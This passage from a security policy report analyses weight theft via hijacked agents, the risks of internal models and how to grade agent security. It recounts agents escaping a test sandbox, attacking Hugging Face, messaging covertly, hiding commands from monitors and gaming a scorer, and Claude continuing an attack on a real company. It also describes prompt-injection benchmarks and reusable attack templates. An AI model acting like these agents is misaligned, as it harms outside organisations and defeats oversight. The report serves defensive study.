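The final figure is about one in 3,700. It would be misleading if someone had estimated each step separately and multiplied the results, because the steps are not independent and one mistake can let an attacker through several at once.

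For example, suppose 2 percent of hijacked agents run with an administrator's credential that lets them open the store, decrypt the weights and remove the cap on outgoing data. The chance of theft through those agents alone is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.54 percent, which is 20 times the figure in the table.

Repeated attempts also complicate the calculation, because filing a bug report takes almost no effort and an attacker can try a thousand times. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 24 percent. They aren't independent, because the last three steps depend mainly on how the company has arranged its network, which hardly changes between attempts.

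Suppose instead that there is a 0.2 percent chance (10 percent of 20 percent of 10 percent) that the company has left the whole route from the agent to the outside world open. With ten attempts, there would be a 77 percent chance that at least one gets past the first three steps, and with a thousand it would be almost certain. The overall chance of theft would still be about 0.2 percent, because every attempt would meet the same barriers.

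A defence that works only most of the time is much less useful against a persistent attacker. Training a model to ignore nine hostile instructions out of ten protects an ordinary user from many attacks, but it only delays someone who can keep trying. Repeated attempts don't weaken network separation and limits on copying in the same way, though a careless change to the network could suddenly open a route to the weights.

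### How long the transfer would take

The time needed to move the weights out is their size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

| What leaves | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
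| A copy compressed to a tenth of the size | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| The 158-kilobyte file in which Guan extracted Copilot's credentials | About a thousandth of a second | 1.3 seconds |

A cap of 1 megabit per second would seriously hinder someone stealing weights, but it might not stop them. In 14 days, Mandiant's median time before detection, a thief could move about 150 gigabytes, which is more than the size of the compressed copy. The limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND offers as an option at SL3 is more than 1,000 times stricter.

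A busy public service can't use such a tight cap. If a company answers 2 billion queries a day and the average answer is 300 tokens of four bytes each, it sends out 2.4 terabytes of text a day. A cap with 10 percent to spare would leave room for 240 gigabytes of other data a day, so a terabyte could leave in about four days. The company could compress its answers, divide the traffic among several data centres with their own caps, or investigate any steady use of the spare capacity.

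A coding agent produces text and rarely needs to send out as much data as the servers that answer customers, so a developer could set a far lower limit on outbound data for the agent's machines. This works only if the agent can't pass files to a machine with a higher limit.

### What is known about the later steps

In a report on its ASL-3 Standard, a set of safeguards for its more capable models, Anthropic lists some controls relevant to the later steps: limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over the software on employees' devices, formal procedures for changing systems, and approval by two people.

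The bandwidth limits would slow the removal of weights, and two-person approval could stop a hijacked agent from opening the weight store with one employee's credential. Change procedures might catch a flaw that the agent added to trusted code. Software controls could block an unknown program like the one in Friendly Fire, but an agent that already has permission to run commands can do damage with approved programs. Anthropic designed these measures to protect weights against non-state attackers, so they give less assurance against a foreign intelligence agency that hijacks an agent.

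Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code inside the company, monitoring of proposed code changes, and separate controls for the weights. The Claude Code monitoring is "offline", meaning it reviews activity after the fact. It could expose a theft spread over 93 days but might come too late to stop one that takes two hours.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

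One incident suggests that access to a model can be separate from access to its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took weights. The contractors may never have tried to, so the incident doesn't show how well the weight store would resist a determined thief.

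Access controls and network isolation have failed by accident elsewhere. RAND describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords and keys, because one access token covered more files than intended. A similar mistake at an AI developer could expose both the stored weights and the keys needed to decrypt them. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, accidentally connect to it about 300 times a year. An agent running continuously on an isolated network could wait for such a connection, although the connection might be too brief to transfer a terabyte.

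None of the three early-step cases reached a frontier developer's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft by any route, including through a hijacked agent, as of December 2025. The published demonstrations didn't test the last three steps, so they don't show how hard those steps would be for someone who had already taken over an agent.

### Which agents belong in a weight standard

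A developer can test whether an agent is a weight security problem by assuming that an attacker already controls it and checking whether the weights would still be safe. If they would, the weight security team can treat the agent like any other untrusted program and leave prompt injection to the application team. An agent that drafts marketing copy on an ordinary laptop, with no route to the weight store, should pass this test.

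Other agents work much closer to the weights. They might repair the software that runs a model, start training jobs or investigate server crashes. Removing their access would protect the weights but might leave them unable to do their work. For these agents, the list of permitted tools is a weight security control and belongs in the weight standard, even if another team runs the agents. The same applies to an agent that takes some of these steps without an attacker, because the network handles a file request the same way whatever the reason for it.

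The AI Now Institute takes a stricter position, recommending that organizations with safety-critical operations keep any agent that can run arbitrary code or access critical systems away from untrusted data. It also doubts that asking a person to approve each action would help. An AI developer that followed this advice near its weights would have to give up some automation, such as letting an agent install and test new libraries by itself on a research cluster.

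To apply this test, an AI developer would have to trace every connection between its agents and the machines that hold its weights, including caches, build servers and package stores that neither security team thinks of as its own. Reviewing only each agent's own permissions can miss these connections. Cline's agent couldn't change the project's code, so a reviewer might have approved it without noticing the cache it shared with the release process.

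## Misuse and misbehaviour of models deployed inside a developer

A model deployed inside its developer can cause harm even when nobody has stolen the weights and the user is authorized. It may have weaker safeguards and wider access to computer systems than any version the public can use.

Such harm doesn't fit the way developers usually divide the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* puts theft and sabotage of models under "Security", dangerous use within the company under "Safeguards", and harm that models cause by themselves under "Alignment". If an agent broke out of an internal test and attacked another company, the people responsible for each area could reasonably expect someone else to handle it.

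### Kinds of internal model

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) wrote the guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They define internal use broadly, to include unreleased models as well as public models that employees run with extra abilities, wider access or fewer filters.

AI companies usually have new models for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, notes that internal models may have permission to use company resources, change code and run commands.

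*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes four main kinds of internal model. The examples below come from that essay, Delaney and colleagues, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

| Kind | Purpose | Example | Why it may be riskier than a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure model | Do the company's own work, such as writing code or monitoring other models | Google's internal coding assistant, which learned from the company's private code | It can reach sensitive systems |
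| Helpful-only model | Show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse | A version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used in a virology trial | It helps with dangerous requests |
| Model organism | Let researchers study bad behaviour by training a model to show it | A model that cheats on its tasks or hides its abilities | It misbehaves by design |
| Permissive variant | Help specialists with work that could also be harmful, such as finding software flaws | GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI offers to vetted security professionals | It has fewer restrictions and sometimes greater abilities |

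A developer may never test a model variant that a few researchers made for a small project, so the danger it poses may be unknown. Even a public inventory may not list such variants separately. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report grouped its internal models by name, and the essay infers that the report counted unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.6 together with the public one.

### Three ways an internal model can do harm

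An employee or intruder can misuse the model. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025, an American government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Staff vetting, access limits and records of who used which model help against such misuse.

An attacker can also use prompt injection or poisoned training data to steer a model that someone else is using. AI Frontiers warns that the damage could spread through later generations of models if the model helps to train them. Developers can screen what the model reads, but the employee using it may be innocent and so give the security team no reason for suspicion.

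Finally, the model can act against its instructions without any attacker. For example, an agent that can't complete a task might break into another system to look for the answer. Vetting employees doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to train the model to stay within its limits and restrict what it can do in case the training fails.

The action checks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends apply whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. The checking software must also withstand attacks by the model itself.

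The number of agents adds to the difficulty. According to *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, AI systems need the same broad access as employees but can outnumber a company's defenders, as outside attackers do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability before choosing safeguards, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

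Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI didn't plan to release it. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for downloading software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, which gave them a way in.

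#### What the agents did

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained internal passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

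Many of the exercises seem to have been impossible, since 198 of them (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored the test. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but expected the scorer to reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

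OpenAI also found that messages other agents posted on the board led some agents to abandon their assigned goals. This resembles indirect prompt injection, although no human attacker wrote the messages.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says the report discloses any important omissions. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

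#### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, as Axios put it. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue |
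| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service, which they had controlled since late June | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it with some flaws closed, and resumed hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research servers | An alert led staff to the earlier activity, and they stopped the test |

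The managers responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although other employees had seen it. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models four days later.

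Some of the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI later found that agents had received rewards for solving tasks by breaking into parts of their environment. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Untrusted code from models must now run in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls, and high-risk work can't reach the internet even through another service.

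OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are on call day and night for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

That claim depends on the monitor receiving accurate records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but either way, a monitor should use logs that the agents can't edit.

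OpenAI has also added procedures for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan because, it says, agents' actions may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The procedures will specify which teams must take part and who can stop an experiment.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into real organizations. Of the three organizations affected, the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

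Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the security company Irregular had left a connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment. The models kept their safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

They behaved differently when they found signs that the targets were real:

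- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, realized that the target was real and stopped.

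Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. This explanation is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after it recognized the truth. Anthropic also sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish one.

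### Which RAND measures would have helped

RAND hasn't assessed these incidents. The table applies measures from its levels by inference.

| Measure | Level | Would it have limited the incidents? | Does it only address data leaving the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces that hinder copying of weights | SL3 | No. The agents didn't need a copy. | Yes |
| Programme against insider threats | SL3 | Probably not. No employee intended any harm. | No |
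| Monitoring and blocking of malicious queries | SL3 | Monitoring might have. Blocking would have prevented the tests from measuring hacking ability. | No |
| Approved programs only | SL4 | Partly. It could protect the servers around a test, but agents have to run new code inside it. | No |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Very little. Commands and passwords are small. | Yes |
| Complete network isolation | SL5 | Yes, if it covered the test machines as well as the weights. | No |

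A cap on outgoing data would have made little difference, even at 400 kilobytes an hour, the strictest setting RAND suggests. Agents could still have sent 48 megabytes in five days, enough for 12,000 requests of 4 kilobytes each. They also took much of the stolen data from Hugging Face, rather than sending it out of OpenAI's network. The cap would not have slowed one agent's download of a private 731-megabyte file.

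Isolation is more useful, but a company could isolate its weights and still leave a test connected to the internet, because an agent can run commands on a different machine from the one that holds the model. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. That separation helped protect Anthropic, but not the three organizations that Claude attacked.

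The SL5 Task Force's draft would keep model-written experiments on a network with no outside connections, although it defers measures specific to misaligned models. Such a network could have protected Hugging Face, but agents could still have attacked OpenAI's other machines on it.

These attacks also matter for weight security. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers and obtained credentials for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and control access to its cloud systems. OpenAI doesn't report any theft of weights, but the agents got further inside a frontier developer than the published attacks on coding agents had.

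Some safeguards outside RAND's levels might have helped more. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A developer can switch off filters that refuse hacking tasks but keep a monitor that stops an agent only when it leaves the test.

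### Proposals for internal models

#### The IAPS recommendations

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should argue that the model is safe to use and examine three things, both for the model and for employees who might misuse it:

- **Means:** what the model can do, and how much more it offers an employee than a public model would.
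- **Motive:** whether the model cheats or takes bait in tests, and how the company vets its staff.
- **Opportunity:** what the model and its users can reach, and who monitors them.

SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use, but Delaney and colleagues say it and similar laws leave companies wide discretion over what to report. They suggest that companies publish a summary of the model's risks and give regulators the details about insider threats confidentially, since those details could help a malicious employee.

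A report on OpenAI's research model could have raised all three concerns. The model was good at hacking, cheated during training and shared a package service with thousands of other agents. But OpenAI didn't discover how much the cheating had increased until it reviewed its records after the attack, so the recommendation would have helped only if OpenAI had done that review earlier.

*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, an earlier IAPS report by Acharya and Delaney, focuses more on government. It recommends that the United States test internal models more widely and share intelligence with developers. It also urges the industry to learn from security practices in nuclear and biological research.

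#### Differential security

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", which would give stronger protection to internal models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model. This protection would at least defend against standard state operations (OC4), roughly equivalent to SL4.

A developer would first list all its internal models, including variants of public ones, and then use an automated process to decide which need full testing. The risk assessment would cover each model's abilities, its access to internal systems, how it differs from the original, and what could happen if someone stole or compromised it, or if it became an insider threat.

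The essay contrasts this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or are expected to reach soon, its "Critical" threshold. A model below that threshold could still be riskier than anything OpenAI sells, and a model could reach the threshold without anyone testing it.

OpenAI's research model would probably have qualified for stronger protection, since it was unreleased, unusually persistent and running without normal safeguards. However, meeting SL4 might not have been enough. The risk assessment includes questions about models that act as insider threats, but developers would still need specific rules for what such a model can access.

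#### Whether stricter protection slows research

AI Frontiers says SL5 would be too expensive for any single company. Isolated networks could slow development and put off researchers who are used to an open culture. To address this, *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that developers survey their staff before tightening security and suggests support such as counselling and flexible working.

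Security work can take staff away from other projects, as it did at Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that from early April the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic said this took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary.

Weak protection also slows research. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents' attacks. Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, so a two-week pause delays an affected project about as much as controls that slow its work by 4 percent all year. The pauses covered only part of each company's research, though, and stricter controls wouldn't prevent every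 incident.

Differential security limits the burden by applying the strictest rules to only some models. Isolating OpenAI's research model would have inconvenienced few people, because few used it. The objection is stronger for a model that automates AI research. Delaney and colleagues expect such models to need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power, so the same restrictions could make them much less useful.

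## Whether application security can be graded in levels

A framework that covered both model weights and applications would need a scale for both. RAND's security levels grade protection against weight theft by the attacker a system should stop, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state with $1 billion. Rating email agents the same way for buyers, with level 3 meaning that an agent can withstand criminal gangs, would work less well for prompt injection, because an attacker's resources are a poor predictor of both the chance of success and the damage.

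Money helps attackers steal weights because they can use it to buy specialists, previously unknown software flaws and time. A prompt injection may need only an email, and although writing an effective prompt takes skill, anyone can copy one that works. The damage depends on the agent's permissions, so an amateur who hijacks an agent with access to a company's payroll can do more harm than a spy agency that hijacks one that only recommends restaurants.

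### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, 100 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
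| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If an agent is made ten times harder to hijack, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which adds little expense if each attempt is an email. If each attempt cost one cent, an invented price, RAND's amateur attacker could make 100,000 attempts with $1,000. RAND's lowest score for an attack covers a chance of success of up to 20 percent. To keep the amateur within that range, the agent could be hijacked no more than about once in 450,000 attempts.

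In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of hijacking any agent, 100 attempts on one agent have a 63 percent chance of hijacking it. If one agent in 100 can always be hijacked and the others never can, the average success rate is the same, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent have only a 1 percent chance of hijacking it. An attacker who tries each of the 100 agents once is certain to hijack the weak one.

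Detection also limits how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure the defender has a probability *d* of blocking the attacker permanently. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*). If *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 10 percent, that chance is about 9 percent.

Attackers can get around this by sending each attempt from a new address, or by practising on their own account with the same product. The provider might notice the practice, but the intended victim would see only the finished attack. Thieves have no comparable way to practise against a developer's weight store.

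### Grading by measured attack success

One way to grade an agent is to attack it and count how often the attacks succeed, but the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found this in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

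CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and hides instructions for a malicious task in the data the agent reads. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 percent. Because the testers used separate tasks for the trial, the increase can't come from attacks that fit only the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

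CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent for at least one success in 25, so all 25 attempts failed in about a fifth of cases. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, that would happen in only about one in 1.5 billion cases. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances when it uses an average for cases that differ in difficulty.

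*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material such as emails, code and web pages. They had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, keep it from revealing this in its final answer. In one scenario, they had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

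The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent, and on Gemini in all 37.

These rates combine clumsy attempts with expert ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker who has practised might therefore need about two tries against Opus, rather than the 200 expected from its 0.5 percent rate. Good attacks can also be reused easily against other targets. With small changes, one template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and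 on nine models.

Real attackers usually know less than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper limit for attacks within a single turn and warn against using them to measure security in real use. Some co-authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had models in the competition, but participants saw the models under random names.

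Newer models do better on older attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 1.5 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Peters-Gill and colleagues also caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed.

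A grade based on attack success would therefore need an expiry date and a detailed description of the test. Developers often release a model with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety. Readers can compare the success rates for injection attacks in two system cards only if they know who wrote the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt them, how many tries the attackers had and what counted as success.

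### Grading by permissions

An agent's permissions determine how much damage a hijacking can do. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than some other tasks, but CAISI argues that it is still a serious risk because of its consequences.

The scale below illustrates how an assessor could grade permissions. It is not an existing standard.

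| Grade | What the agent can do | Worst likely result of a hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read public pages and answer its user | A false answer |
| B | Also read private data, but send nothing to anyone else | A false answer about private matters, such as a medical record |
| C | Also send messages, change records or spend money within fixed limits | A leak, or a loss up to the limit |
| D | Run any code, or act without fixed limits | Loss of the machine and everything it can reach |

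An agent's permissions can matter more than the choice of model. If an attack has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding against an agent that can spend $50,000, the expected loss is $250 per attempt. If the chance is 8.5 percent but the agent can spend only $100, the expected loss is $8.50.

Assessors can check permissions without hiring skilled attackers, and a grade based on permissions doesn't become outdated when someone invents a new prompt. But the permissions an agent needs can be hard to define because they change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. An assessor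 would have to grade the broadest permissions the agent could receive, even if it rarely uses them.

Agents can also gain permissions indirectly. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent with few permissions may persuade a more privileged one to act for it. It also notes that plug-ins for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, inherit the permissions of the program that runs them. The Cline agent would have received a low grade because it couldn't change the project's code, but that grade would have been misleading because the agent shared a cache with the release process.

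Grading by permissions also fails to account for good defences. Two agents that can both pay invoices would receive the same grade, even if separate software limited one of them to paying approved suppliers.

### Grading by guarantees enforced outside the model

A third approach grades the restrictions that ordinary software places on an agent, whatever its model decides to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a well-known design of this kind. It works as follows:

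1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the outside data. It writes a program that sets out the steps and the tools to use.
2. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted data, but cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each use of a tool.

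Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. Hidden text in the notes can't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger, because the privileged model never receives that text. Untrusted data can only influence which of the planned steps the program runs.

The text could still corrupt the summary. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could also replace it with another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's rules on data can block such a diversion, for example by letting private information go only to people permitted to read it.

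#### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as performing tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss of performance when several agents worked together. They gave each team 97 harmless tasks and left out the optional rules on data. They tested CaMeL on each agent separately, and then tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL, which also controls what agents pass to each other.

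| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

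Running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Most of the failed tasks failed because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when the data shows that one is necessary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call multi-CaMeL's reduction in task completion modest for the strongest models. That description is generous for GPT-5.5, which lost almost a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete here. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, its completion rate fell only from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. Fable 5's low scores partly reflect refusals of harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either version of CaMeL.

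#### Guarantees that fail between agents

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator got the data from a database agent, but the database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator then put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request and sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

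The team of agents lacked the protection CaMeL is meant to provide, even though each agent had it. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, but its current software may still miss some indirect ways in which untrusted data affects a value treated as trusted. A grade for one agent therefore doesn't automatically apply to a product that combines several.

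#### What a guarantee covers

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, labels data to show whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on. However, FIDES also completed fewer harmless tasks. In banking, the basic agent completed 98.8 percent of them, while FIDES completed 65 percent with the checks off and 52.5 percent with them on. In office work, the figures were 75, 63.5 and 59 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from the way FIDES hides untrusted data from its main model, which GPT-4o handled poorly, rather than from the checks.

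AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded, for example, those in which the policy had blocked or allowed the action. This is reasonable, but zero successes here refers only to actions the policy forbids. A company could earn a high grade with a policy that forbids very little, so assessors would have to examine the policy as well as the software that enforces it.

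### Combining the three measures

| Measure | What it shows | What can make the grade misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | How well the agent resisted particular attacks | New attacks, or practice by the attacker |
| Permissions | How much damage a hijacking could do | Permissions that change or pass between agents |
| Enforced guarantees | Which actions the agent can't take, whatever it reads | A weak policy, or a path that avoids the checks |

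A single scale of levels would hide these differences, but a standard could base the guarantees an agent needs on its permissions. An agent that only reads public pages might need no outside enforcement. One that pays invoices might need software that limits the amount and the recipients, and one that runs arbitrary code might need isolation as well. Attack tests would measure the harm that the rules still allow, such as false summaries.

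Li and colleagues, all affiliated with the AI search company Perplexity, recommend a similar combination of several layers of defence, with fixed policy checks for actions that have serious consequences. Perplexity sells agents, so it has an interest in a standard that permits them, but the proposal would also set stricter requirements for its riskier products.

### Whether any grade would be enough for critical uses

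AI Now advises organizations not to use agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It argues that the architecture of current models prevents them from distinguishing safe instructions from untrusted data. It also thinks companies will struggle to fully solve the problem by giving agents less autonomy. If this is right, even an agent with the highest security grade would not be secure enough to use in critical infrastructure such as a power station.

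*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts much of this diagnosis. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. But it points out that operating systems already run programs they don't trust, by checking each action a program requests. The checks should be predictable software rather than another model. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a guard correctly denies access 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent. The guard in the Friendly Fire attack, which AI Now cites in support, was a classifier, so the attack provides little evidence about fixed checks.

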